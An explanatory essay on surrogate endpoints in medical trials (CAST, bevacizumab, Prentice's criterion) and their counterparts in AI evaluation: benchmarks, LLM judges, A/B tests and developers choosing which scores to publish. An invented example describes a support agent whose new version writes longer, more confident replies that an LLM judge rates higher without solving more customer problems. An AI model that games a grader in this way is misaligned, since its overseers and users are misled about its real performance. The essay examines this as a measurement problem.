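# Developer-chosen success metrics and the lessons of surrogate endpoints in medicine

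## Stand-in measures of success in medicine and in AI

A clinical trial compares people who receive a treatment with people who do not, and the quantity on which it compares them is its endpoint, or outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) keep a glossary of such terms, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). The glossary states that a precise definition of an endpoint specifies what the investigators assess, when, and with which tools. "Fewer strokes" would be too vague, so a trial of a blood-pressure drug might count the patients in each group who have a first stroke within five years, with a brain scan to confirm each one. Most drug trials record several endpoints. The primary outcome is the one (occasionally two or three) that the investigators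 name in advance as deciding whether the trial succeeded.

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that a trial uses in place of a patient-relevant outcome, one that directly affects how long people live, how they feel or how well they function, because it is expected to predict that outcome. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of strokes. Most people with high blood pressure feel nothing, but lowering it makes a stroke less likely. The evidence for this surrogate is good. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, many trials of many different drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the upper figure in a reading) reduces the risk of stroke.

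A surrogate endpoint can make a trial much smaller and shorter, as some invented figures show. Suppose that one patient in a hundred has a stroke each year and that a new drug prevents a quarter of these strokes. Over five years, about 5 per cent of untreated patients will have a stroke, compared with 3.75 per cent of treated patients. The investigators need about 4,200 patients in each group, all followed for five years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Suppose the same drug also lowers systolic pressure by an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points between patients. A trial that measures blood pressure instead then needs only about 140 patients in each group and gives an answer within weeks, because every patient provides a reading and only about one in twenty has a stroke. Shorter trials also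 save money. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from a think tank that wants more and better surrogates, puts the cost of each extra year of a trial at up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

Surrogates are common. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45 per cent of new drugs based on one. *A framework for the definition and interpretation*, by Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, puts the share of published trials with a surrogate as primary outcome at 20 to 80 per cent. The range is wide because people disagree about what counts as a surrogate. A blood test clearly does, but some people see how far a patient can walk, or how often a patient has chest pain, as a benefit in itself, while others see it as a stand-in for survival. Patients seemed more willing than clinicians and regulators to call such measures surrogates.

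The strength of evidence behind surrogate endpoints varies. For a "validated" surrogate such as blood pressure, clinical data show that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a sound biological rationale but does not yet have that clinical data. The FDA can still accept it for early approval of drugs for serious diseases, with later trials to check whether the benefit appears.

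### The counterparts in AI

AI developers have the same difficulty, since the benefits of a system in use are slow and difficult to observe. The most familiar stand-in is the benchmark, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. For example, a benchmark can be a few hundred programming problems with automatic tests that mark each solution right or wrong. Every system is given the same tasks, so the scores are comparable.

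Offline evaluation tests an AI system on stored tasks, without real users. Benchmarks are one form, and a company can also build a private evaluation from its customers' past questions. Many of these tasks have no answer key, so developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that grades another system's outputs. The judge's grade stands in for a human's grade, which is itself a stand-in for whatever the output was supposed to achieve.

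In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns real users to the old or the new version of a product and compares the results, much as a trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo. All of these measures stand in for the intended value, the real-world good that the system is meant to deliver, which corresponds to the patient-relevant outcome in medicine.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the theory of surrogate endpoints to AI products. Its example is a customer-support agent, a language model that answers customers' tickets. In the offline evaluation, a judge grades whether each sampled reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy. In the A/B test, the company counts the customers whose problem stays solved, with no hand-off to a human and no second contact within seven days. The judge's grade is a surrogate for the solved problem, just as blood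 pressure is a surrogate for stroke.

An A/B test resembles a randomised trial in its design, but the company still decides what to count, and Schultzberg lists engagement and revenue alongside resolution rate as possible outcomes. Customers may spend longer with a support agent because it is useful or because it is slow to reach the point. Randomisation shows that the new version caused the change, but whether the change was good depends on what the company counted.

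### Poor proxies and selected measures

A stand-in measure can mislead because it is a poor proxy that does not track the outcome it stands for, even when people chose it in good faith. It can also mislead because someone picked, dropped or redefined it after seeing the results. Most of the confusion about measures of success comes from treating these two separate faults as one.

The standard medical warning about poor proxies is biostatistician Thomas Fleming's line that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". The Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) records a talk in which he explained why. The surrogate may not be on the causal path to the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV who have more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are much less likely to pass on the virus, yet raising the count with a drug late in pregnancy does not affect transmission.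 Or the disease may cause harm in several ways, and the treatment may block only the one that the surrogate reflects. The treatment may also cause harm that the surrogate misses, as with heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths.

A surrogate can also make an effective treatment look useless. Researchers studying gamma-interferon in children with a rare immune disorder had planned to judge it by how well the children's cells killed bacteria. They worried that this measure might mislead them, so they ran a year-long trial that measured actual illness instead. The drug cut serious infections by 70 per cent but had no effect on the laboratory measure, so they would have rejected it if they had kept to their original plan.

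AI also has poor proxies that were chosen innocently. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. A developer who reports a good BBQ score may therefore be unknowingly reporting that the model reasons well. This matters because commercial developers often publish no other bias score with a new model. A developer can make this mistake without having seen any results before choosing the metric.

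A sound proxy can also stop being a good measure once people make it their target. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern, known as Goodhart's law, in AI benchmarks.

Selecting favourable results can mislead even when every measure is good. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) considers a drug that has no effect. By the usual statistical standard, a trial with one endpoint has a 2.5 per cent chance of falsely showing a benefit. If success on any of several independent endpoints would count, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.975ⁿ, where n is the number of endpoints. This is about 5 per cent for two endpoints, 7 per cent for three and 22 per cent for ten. The increase may be smaller if the endpoints are related. Investigators can correct for it, but only if they fix the list of endpoints and the analysis before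 they see the data. A reader who sees one favourable result, and does not know that there were nine others, cannot make this correction.

Invented results for the support agent show that each fault can occur without the other. One company announces before any test that it will judge its new version only by the LLM judge's grades. The share of replies that pass rises from 78 to 86 per cent, and the company publishes that result. But the new version merely writes longer and more confident replies, which the judge grades higher, and just as many customers have to come back. The measure was a poor proxy even though the company did not report selectively.

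A second company measures solved problems directly. It could count customers who make no further contact within 7, 14 or 30 days, or ask them whether the problem is gone. All four measures are fair, but the company does not commit to any of them in advance. Its new version is no better than the old one. Three of the measures show no difference, but the 14-day count shows a gain by chance, and the company publishes that one.

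A dated public record of the chosen measure would have revealed that the second company departed from its plan. It would not have helped with the first company, which kept to its plan but lacked evidence that the judge's grades predict solved problems. Such evidence would not have kept the second company to its plan.

### Who chooses the measure

In drug development, the sponsor of a trial, usually the company that makes the drug, proposes the endpoint. If the sponsor wants to rely on a surrogate that has never been the main basis for approval in that use, the FDA offers an early meeting to discuss it and may ask for further studies first. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists surrogates that the agency has accepted or would accept, and leaves out those for which later trials failed to show the expected benefit.

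A public register then records the choice. *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the sponsor or its chief investigator to enter each primary outcome on ClinicalTrials.gov, with the metric and the time of measurement, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. At that point there are hardly any results to choose among. Phase 1 drug trials, the earliest stage, are exempt. False entries can lead to fines.

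None of this guarantees that the chosen measure is a good one. The Institute for Progress describes how the FDA has historically decided which surrogates to accept drug by drug, in private discussions and without a uniform standard of proof. It cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates in use for chronic diseases other than cancer. The review found no published meta-analysis (a pooled study of many trials) linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients for 22 of them, and only 3 of the other 15 showed consistently strong links. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it cleared a protein from the brain, although large trials had already shown that clearing this protein did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, and the drug later left the market. Some investigators have also reported outcomes other than those they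 declared in the register. Still, a sponsor has to persuade someone else that its measure is adequate, and outsiders can look up what it promised to measure.

AI developers commonly build a system, choose how to measure it, run the tests and publish the scores themselves. Outsiders also test some systems, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes in-house evaluation from evaluation by contractors and by independent parties. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols, as Dave and colleagues note. But developers largely choose which scores accompany a new model. Carro, Burnell and colleagues found in *PREP-Eval* that recent reports from some of the largest developers gave very little information on why they used the benchmarks they did, or on whether the model had also taken tests that went unreported. When developers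 gave a reason, it was mostly that a benchmark was popular. Carro and colleagues compare the developers' incentive to that of drug companies, which also gain from favourable results.

A benchmark's popularity is some reason to trust it, though a weak one. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmarks from five developers' release reports and kept those that at least two reports cited, assuming that a test carries real weight if rivals separately chose it for their "report card". This agreement makes it less likely that one developer picked a test because its models happened to do well on it, but all of the developers could still be using the same poor proxy.

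There is a fair case for letting developers choose the metrics, since they know their systems best. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, and concluded that only developers can report with authority on matters such as the origin of training data, costs and infrastructure. Outside tests also tend to lag. Unless a developer grants early access, independent testers cannot start until the model is released, and the developer may have replaced it by the time their results appear. Developers also use internal measures to guide daily work. A team that rewords an instruction to the model, or swaps one model for another, wants to know the same day whether it has made things worse, and it cannot run an A/B test or consult a regulator over every such change.

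The first of these arguments is weakened by the fact that developers do not necessarily publish what they know. Reuel and colleagues scored evaluations of social impact for detail on a scale from 0 to 3. The developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The real difference is probably smaller, because they found the outside work by searching for these subjects. But one developer told them that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

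The argument from daily work is much stronger, but it covers only measures that stay inside the company. Medicine allows a similar freedom at a similar stage. Drug companies screen compounds by whatever laboratory measures they find useful, and they have to register only the later trials, which doctors and regulators will act on. People already act on published AI scores. Reuel and colleagues observe that policymakers and users commonly rely on the results developers disclose instead of running their own tests.

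## Heart-rhythm drugs that corrected the sign and raised deaths

In the 1980s, doctors relied on a stand-in measure when they prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack. These beats, called ventricular premature depolarisations, occur when the heart's lower chambers contract too early. They are a sign and often not a symptom, because a portable recorder can detect them but many patients feel nothing. The drugs corrected the sign, but in a large trial, more than twice as many patients died among those given either of two of these drugs as among those given placebo.

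Doctors reasoned that reducing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would mean fewer fatal rhythms, and the evidence seemed to support them. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's entry in the US register, reports that 8 to 15 per cent of people who recovered from a heart attack died in the following year. About half of those deaths were sudden, presumably because the heart's rhythm failed, and patients with extra beats were at higher risk. The trial's main report, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991), cites earlier findings that rhythm disturbances predicted cardiac death independently of how poorly the left ventricle worked, which suggested that the extra beats were not merely a sign of a badly damaged heart.

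In earlier trials, beta-blockers were the only rhythm drugs that had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and they do much else besides steadying the rhythm. Trials of other rhythm drugs had shown no significant benefit, but most were small and did not select patients with frequent extra beats, so they did not settle whether suppressing those beats would prevent deaths. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a 500-patient pilot study from 1982 to 1986, which was too small to detect an effect on deaths, and then the full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

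### The trial

CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 centres and aimed for 4,400. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the patients had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They had mild symptoms or none. The investigators tested the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Their primary outcome was death from a rhythm disturbance, and death from any cause was secondary.

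Every patient first went through a run-in, a period in which doctors openly gave the drugs and adjusted the dose while a recorder counted the beats. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered the run-in by the end of March 1989, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75 per cent. The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

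The run-in made CAST a favorable test of the surrogate, because a drug had already suppressed the extra beats of every patient in the comparison. Without the run-in, a disappointing result might have meant only that the drugs failed to suppress extra beats in many patients. Patients given placebo had also responded to a drug during the run-in, so the comparison stayed fair.

The investigators designed the trial to test only for a benefit, with a one-sided significance threshold of 5 per cent. The data monitoring board tightened the threshold to 2.5 per cent and added an equally strict test for harm. In April 1989 the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide because 56 of 730 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. Maloney (1989) reported manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people in the United States were then taking one of the two drugs. Frightened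 patients called their doctors, who knew only what the newspapers had printed. The moricizine part of the trial continued until August 1991, when it also ended early because of excess deaths.

Echt and colleagues published the final count for encainide and flecainide in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
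| Rhythm disturbance | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac cause | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac cause | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 (8.3 per cent) died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5 per cent) on placebo. Patients on the drugs were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to die. The difference of 4.8 percentage points amounts to one extra death for about every 21 patients treated.

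A doctor in ordinary practice could hardly have noticed that the drugs were raising deaths. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, angina, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common on the drugs and on placebo. The death rate on the drugs would not have stood out either, since doctors expected 8 to 15 per cent of patients to die in the year after a heart attack. (The comparison is rough, because some patients joined CAST long after their heart attack.) Only the placebo group showed how many of these patients would have lived without the drugs.

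Doctors had chosen this poor proxy in good faith, and no register would have exposed the fault.

### Why the correlate failed

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) lists three reasons a surrogate can fail: it may not be on the causal path to the outcome, the disease may lead to the outcome by other paths, or the treatment may have effects unrelated to the surrogate. Fleming later described the same causes to the Institute of Medicine. Prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, is not on the causal path. Its correlation with prostate cancer is enough to help doctors detect the disease and judge its likely course, but lowering the protein does not necessarily help the patient.

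Researchers wanted to judge antibiotics by whether they cleared a resistant bacterium from the gut, instead of counting the bloodstream infections it causes. The concern was that infections could also start elsewhere. The bacterium also lives on the skin, and an antibiotic could clear the gut without removing that source.

Fleming attributed the deaths among patients taking encainide and flecainide to the drugs' own effects, and also cited drugs such as milrinone that improved the heart's pumping but increased deaths.

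The extra beats may well also have been off the causal path to death, or on only one of several paths. If scarred heart muscle produces both the extra beats and the fatal rhythms, suppressing the beats doesn't reduce the danger. That would explain a lack of benefit, but for deaths to rise, the drugs must have done some harm themselves. How they did so was still unknown in 1991. They may have made a new heart attack harder to survive. Eleven patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo, although non-fatal heart attacks were equally common in the two groups.

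### Better readings and more deaths

A drug can improve a surrogate and still kill people, even when better surrogate results are associated with better survival. Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators assign 1,000 patients to a drug and 1,000 to placebo, and later sort each group by the number of extra heartbeats.

| | Placebo: patients | Placebo: deaths | Drug: patients | Drug: deaths |
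|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few extra beats | 200 | 4 (2%) | 900 | 72 (8%) |
| Many extra beats | 800 | 40 (5%) | 100 | 12 (12%) |
| All | 1,000 | 44 (4.4%) | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) |

The drug raises the share of patients with few extra beats from 20 to 90 per cent. In both groups, patients with few extra beats die less often than patients with many. At the placebo group's death rates, 18 of the 900 patients with few extra beats on the drug would die, as would 5 of the other 100, for a total of 23. That would be roughly half the number of deaths in the placebo group, but nearly twice as many patients died on the drug as on placebo.

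Chen, Geng and Jia named this pattern the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. Simple arithmetic explains it. The drug added 6 or 7 percentage points of risk for every patient, regardless of its effect on the extra beats. Because the event it was meant to prevent was uncommon, the predicted benefit was only 2.1 points (from 4.4 to 2.3 per cent), and any direct harm larger than that would have reversed the result.

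Studying only the patients who take the drug would not help, because their death rate is 8 per cent if the drug suppresses the extra beats and 12 per cent if it does not. A doctor could easily take this difference as proof that suppression saves lives.

Something similar happened with epoetin, a drug that raises the share of red cells in the blood of people with kidney failure. Fleming described a trial that compared a standard dose with a high one. Within both groups, each 10-point increase in the red-cell share was associated with a 30 per cent lower risk of death. The high dose raised the share by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose did, so the investigators could expect the death rate to fall by at least 25 per cent. Instead, it rose by 30 per cent, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

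### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the year CAST stopped the first two drugs, Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*: a measure is a surrogate only if a test for any effect of treatment on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. To make this workable, Prentice required the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect, so that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received adds no information about the outcome.

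Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, give the criterion in a simple form for an outcome that either happens or does not. Let T be the outcome, S the surrogate and X the treatment. Then

P(T | S, X) = P(T | S).

The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, so P(T | S) must differ from P(T). The reason for the criterion becomes clear when we write out the risk under each treatment as a sum over the possible values of the surrogate:

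P(T | X) = Σ P(T | S, X) × P(S | X).

A treatment can change this sum through the first factor, the risk at a given surrogate value, or the second, how many patients have each value. Prentice's criterion rules out a change in the first. The criterion fails in the invented trial because patients with few extra beats have a 2 per cent risk on placebo and an 8 per cent risk on the drug. If it had held, the drug group would have had the predicted 23 deaths.

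The criterion is difficult to check, partly because doing so takes a trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome. The surrogate was supposed to replace that long and expensive trial.

Even a large trial may not show how much of a drug's effect a surrogate explains. Freedman and colleagues examined a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either cholestyramine, a drug that lowers it, or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. About 6.9 per cent of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.8 per cent on placebo. When the statisticians adjusted for each man's cholesterol after one year, the estimated effect of the drug fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. This was consistent with Prentice's criterion, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of the effect that cholesterol explained was too wide to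 settle the question, running from 7 to 591 per cent. At the low end, cholesterol explained little of the effect. A share above 100 per cent would mean that the drug also did harm by some other path, and that the fall in cholesterol more than made up for it.

To meet the criterion, investigators must show that no effect remains, but failing to find one is weak evidence unless the trial is very precise. Freedman and colleagues calculated that the drug's overall effect should be at least four times its standard error. In the cholesterol trial it was about twice, and reaching four times would have taken roughly three and a half times as many men. Even then, if cholesterol explained all of the drug's effect, the trial would have had only about a 25 per cent chance of showing that it explained at least three-quarters.

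The comparison also loses the protection of randomisation. A patient on placebo may have few extra beats because their heart is healthier, while a patient on the drug may have just as few because the drug suppressed them. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that later statisticians rejected causal conclusions from Prentice's test.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding measures that would meet the criterion. An earlier trial had produced important differences between its groups in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. The Institute for Progress considers the criterion too rigid because a surrogate rarely captures the whole effect of a treatment. Statisticians now mostly ask whether treatments' effects on the surrogate predict their effects on the outcome across many trials.

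### Surrogates that held, and torcetrapib

Some surrogates have proved reliable. One is HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. Fleming judged that keeping it undetectable for a year in patients with advanced infection (a CD4 count below 150) is probably a fairly reliable sign that a treatment prevents AIDS illnesses and death. He was less sure about newly infected people, whose prognosis depends on what happens over a much longer time.

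LDL cholesterol is a more instructive example because its link to survival changed with the drugs used. In a pooled analysis of 50 trials, diets and early drugs lowered LDL by about 10 per cent. Deaths from heart disease fell, but deaths from other causes rose, and overall survival did not improve. Statins later lowered LDL by about 30 per cent, and those reductions did predict better survival. The larger reduction may explain part of the difference, but the rise in other deaths suggests that some of the earlier treatments also did harm that an LDL reading could not show.

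By the time drug developers tested torcetrapib, the case for cholesterol as a surrogate looked strong. Investigators gave the drug with atorvastatin, a statin, to lower LDL further and raise HDL, the kind of cholesterol associated with a lower risk of heart disease. They had to end the trial early because deaths, heart attacks and strokes increased. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol readings would not have revealed. The investigators found the harm because they counted deaths and heart attacks as well as measuring cholesterol.

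A surrogate measure is valid only for a particular class of treatment. Prentice pointed out in 1989 that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but hardly in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. The torcetrapib result did not show that the evidence for statins was wrong, because that evidence concerned LDL cholesterol under statins and people had stretched it to cover a drug that worked differently. Similarly, beta-blockers, encainide and flecainide all steady the heart rhythm, but beta-blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack, while the other two drugs increased them.

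The same caution applies to an LLM judge that grades a customer-support agent. A company might find that the judge's grades track solved problems when it only rewords the agent's instructions. If the company then trains a new model to score highly with that judge, it has changed the treatment, and it has little reason to trust the grades based on the earlier evidence.

The width of a class is a matter of judgement. Freedman and colleagues would accept a validated surrogate for other treatments thought to act through the same pathway, and Fleming was also more willing to extend one when the mechanism was the same. But people are often wrong about mechanisms. Fleming agreed that showing a surrogate works for many different kinds of treatment would strengthen the case for extending it, but he added that cholesterol had seemed to pass that test until torcetrapib.

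Evidence that a moderate reduction in a surrogate measure helps patients does not establish that a larger reduction will help them more. Doctors manage type 2 diabetes using haemoglobin A1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. In the ACCORD trial, a strategy of aggressively lowering A1c towards normal increased deaths.

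## Cancer drugs approved on tumour measurements

CAST counted deaths only after the heart-rhythm drugs were in wide use. The FDA often deliberately follows the same order with cancer drugs. It approves a drug based on its effect on tumours, and the company finds out later whether patients live longer.

Cancer trials mainly use three endpoints. The FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) defines overall survival as the time from randomisation until death from any cause. Progression-free survival is the time until the tumour grows past a set threshold or the patient dies, whichever comes first. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, which is at least 30 per cent under the usual rules for reading scans (Olivier, Haslam and colleagues, *Bedside implications of the use of surrogate endpoints*, 2024).

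Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, classify progression-free survival as a surrogate because patients do not feel their tumour cross the threshold for progression, though they acknowledge that others disagree. The name can mislead, because a drug can add five months of progression-free survival without extending life if the tumour grows faster afterwards or the drug does harm in some other way.

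Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so investigators can measure a response rate in a single-arm trial, in which every patient receives the drug. They need a comparison group to measure an effect on survival, because nobody knows how long the same patients would have lived without the drug.

Early approval on a "reasonably likely" surrogate is called accelerated approval, and the FDA introduced it in 1992 to get HIV drugs to patients sooner. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial. The FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails or the company neglects to run it. Each approval covers one indication, or use of the drug, so a drug can lose one approval and keep the others. Fortune (2024) reported that 85 per cent of accelerated approvals go to cancer drugs. The FDA still grants these approvals. The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants an accelerated approval to neladalkib for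 ALK+ NSCLC* (2026) reported one for a lung-cancer drug in December 2026.

Many drugs also receive regular approval on a surrogate. Between 2009 and 2014 the FDA approved drugs for 83 cancer indications, 31 of them on response rate and 24 on progression-free survival. By Kemp and Prasad's count, 25 of those 55 were accelerated approvals. The other 30 were regular approvals, which do not require the company to run any further trial to test whether the drug works.

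### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. It was already approved for other cancers when Genentech applied to sell it for breast cancer that had spread. Doctors can rarely cure breast cancer at that stage, and median survival at the time was 18 to 24 months. The main trial, E2100, randomly assigned patients to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, alone or with bevacizumab. Pazdur (2010), who ran the FDA's office for cancer drugs, set out the results in the agency's *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*.

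Adding bevacizumab to paclitaxel lengthened median progression-free survival by 5.5 months. The hazard ratio was 0.48, so at any given time patients on the combination were progressing or dying at about half the rate of those on paclitaxel alone. Tumours responded in 48.9 per cent of patients on the combination, compared with 22.2 per cent on paclitaxel alone. Overall survival did not differ significantly. The hazard ratio for death was 0.87 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.72 to 1.05), so the true effect could have been anything from a 28 per cent lower death rate to a 5 per cent higher one.

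In December 2007 the FDA's outside advisers on cancer drugs voted 5 to 4 against approving the drug. But several of them considered a 5.5-month delay in progression a benefit in itself, and the survival figures made serious harm look unlikely. The FDA granted accelerated approval in February 2008, on condition that two ongoing trials, AVADO and RIBBON1, verify the effect. Both found a statistically significant but much shorter delay.

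| Trial | Chemotherapy | Hazard ratio for progression or death | Gain in median progression-free survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 0.48 | 5.5 months |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.62 | 0.9 months |
| RIBBON1 | Taxane or anthracycline | 0.64 | 1.2 months |
| RIBBON1 | Capecitabine | 0.69 | 2.9 months |

Neither trial showed longer survival. Severe side effects increased, including bleeding, strokes, heart attacks and wounds that did not heal. The FDA attributed the deaths of 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of trial patients to the drug. Genentech also had no evidence that patients felt better. Its trials had not recorded the symptoms of progression, and patients had few or no symptoms when they joined.

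Early stopping may explain part of the difference. The investigators stopped E2100 at a planned interim analysis, after 357 of the 546 expected events, whereas AVADO and RIBBON1 ran almost to their planned end. The E2100 analysis allowed for early stopping, so its finding that bevacizumab delayed progression was valid. But a trial that stops once the results look good enough is more likely to stop when chance has exaggerated the drug's benefit, so it tends to overestimate the effect. Pazdur found no evidence for the alternative explanation that bevacizumab works unusually well with paclitaxel.

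In July 2010 the FDA's advisers voted 12 to 1 for withdrawing bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer. Many patients and families told the FDA that the drug had helped, but doctors gave it on top of chemotherapy, so nobody could tell from a single case what it had added. After a hearing in June 2011 the advisers voted for withdrawal again, this time unanimously (Jones and Ellis, 2011, *Potential withdrawal of bevacizumab for the treatment of breast cancer*). The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the approval on 18 November 2011, three years and nine months after it was granted (The ASCO Post, *FDA Commissioner Announces Decision on Bevacizumab*). Ten years later, *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* (Schnog, Samson and colleagues, 2021) found that a leading US treatment guideline still included bevacizumab for breast cancer.

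### What later trials found for other drugs

The FDA acted on clear results from bevacizumab's confirmatory trials, but many other drugs never had clear results. Kemp and Prasad describe an audit of 36 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on a surrogate. After a median of 4.4 years, randomised trials had shown longer survival for 5 of them and no improvement for 18, and the effect of the other 13 was still unknown. Kemp and Prasad date these approvals to 2004–2008, but Schnog and colleagues give 2008–2012, which is almost certainly right because the audit appeared in 2015 and earlier approvals would have had a much longer follow-up.

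A drug that does not extend life may still be worth taking if patients feel better on it. Researchers therefore looked for evidence on quality of life for the 18 drugs that had not improved survival. One drug improved it, six made no significant difference, two made it worse and four had mixed results. There was no evidence for the remaining five. Of the 17 drugs without a clear benefit of either kind, only one had lost its approval. Some of the 17 may still help, since a trial can miss a modest gain, but patients were taking them without knowing whether they did.

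Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*, found a similar pattern in 67 trials behind 60 approvals between January 2006 and January 2025. In 28 of these trials, the primary outcome was a surrogate. Survival improved in 11 of the 28, significantly in 7, and quality of life improved in 5. The other 39 trials had overall survival as a primary outcome, alone or alongside progression-free survival, and their median survival gain was only 2.1 months. Measuring overall survival did not make the drugs much better, but it let patients know how much extra time to expect. Evidence of that kind has become less common. None of the 17 trials behind approvals before 2015 was single-arm, compared with 12 of the 50 since.

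Defenders of accelerated approval usually count conversions, in which the FDA later turns an accelerated approval into a regular one. In *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022) judged the programme "largely successful" because the FDA had converted half of all accelerated approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. They worked for the drug company Amgen, but other researchers have found similar rates. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* counted 102 conversions and 31 withdrawals among 167 cancer indications by August 2024.

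Conversion is a poor measure of success, however, because the FDA can convert an approval without evidence that patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, a 2024 study in *JAMA*, examined 46 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017 and had more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63 per cent of them, but only 43 per cent of the 46 had shown an improvement in survival or quality of life. Across the study's full sample to 2023, the FDA converted seven indications on the basis of response rate, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues examined 90 indications. The FDA regarded the benefit as verified for 51, although only 27 of the 90 had evidence of longer survival.

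Cancer drugs that extend life tend to reach regular approval sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that indications with a survival benefit took a median of 2.15 years to reach it, compared with 3.70 years for the rest. A drug that has gone many years without confirmation is therefore less likely to extend life.

### Testing a surrogate across trials

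Patients whose tumours grow slowly live longer, but this individual-level association may only mean that some cancers are less aggressive than others. A regulator needs a trial-level association, in which drugs that delay progression more also extend life more. This requirement is weaker than Prentice's criterion, because the surrogate only has to predict the effect on survival, not capture all of it.

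To test for it, statisticians collect randomised trials that measured both outcomes. Each trial becomes one point on a graph, with its effect on the surrogate, x, along the bottom and its effect on survival, y, up the side. The statisticians fit a straight line, y = a + bx, and calculate

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the mean of y),

with both distances measured vertically. If R² is 1, every trial lies on the line and the surrogate predicts the survival effect exactly. If it is 0, the line predicts no better than the average would.

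The example below uses eight invented trials in each of two cancers. It compares months and weights every trial equally to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, whereas real analyses usually compare hazard ratios and give large trials more weight.

| Progression-free survival gained (months) | Overall survival gained, cancer A (months) | Overall survival gained, cancer B (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
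| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
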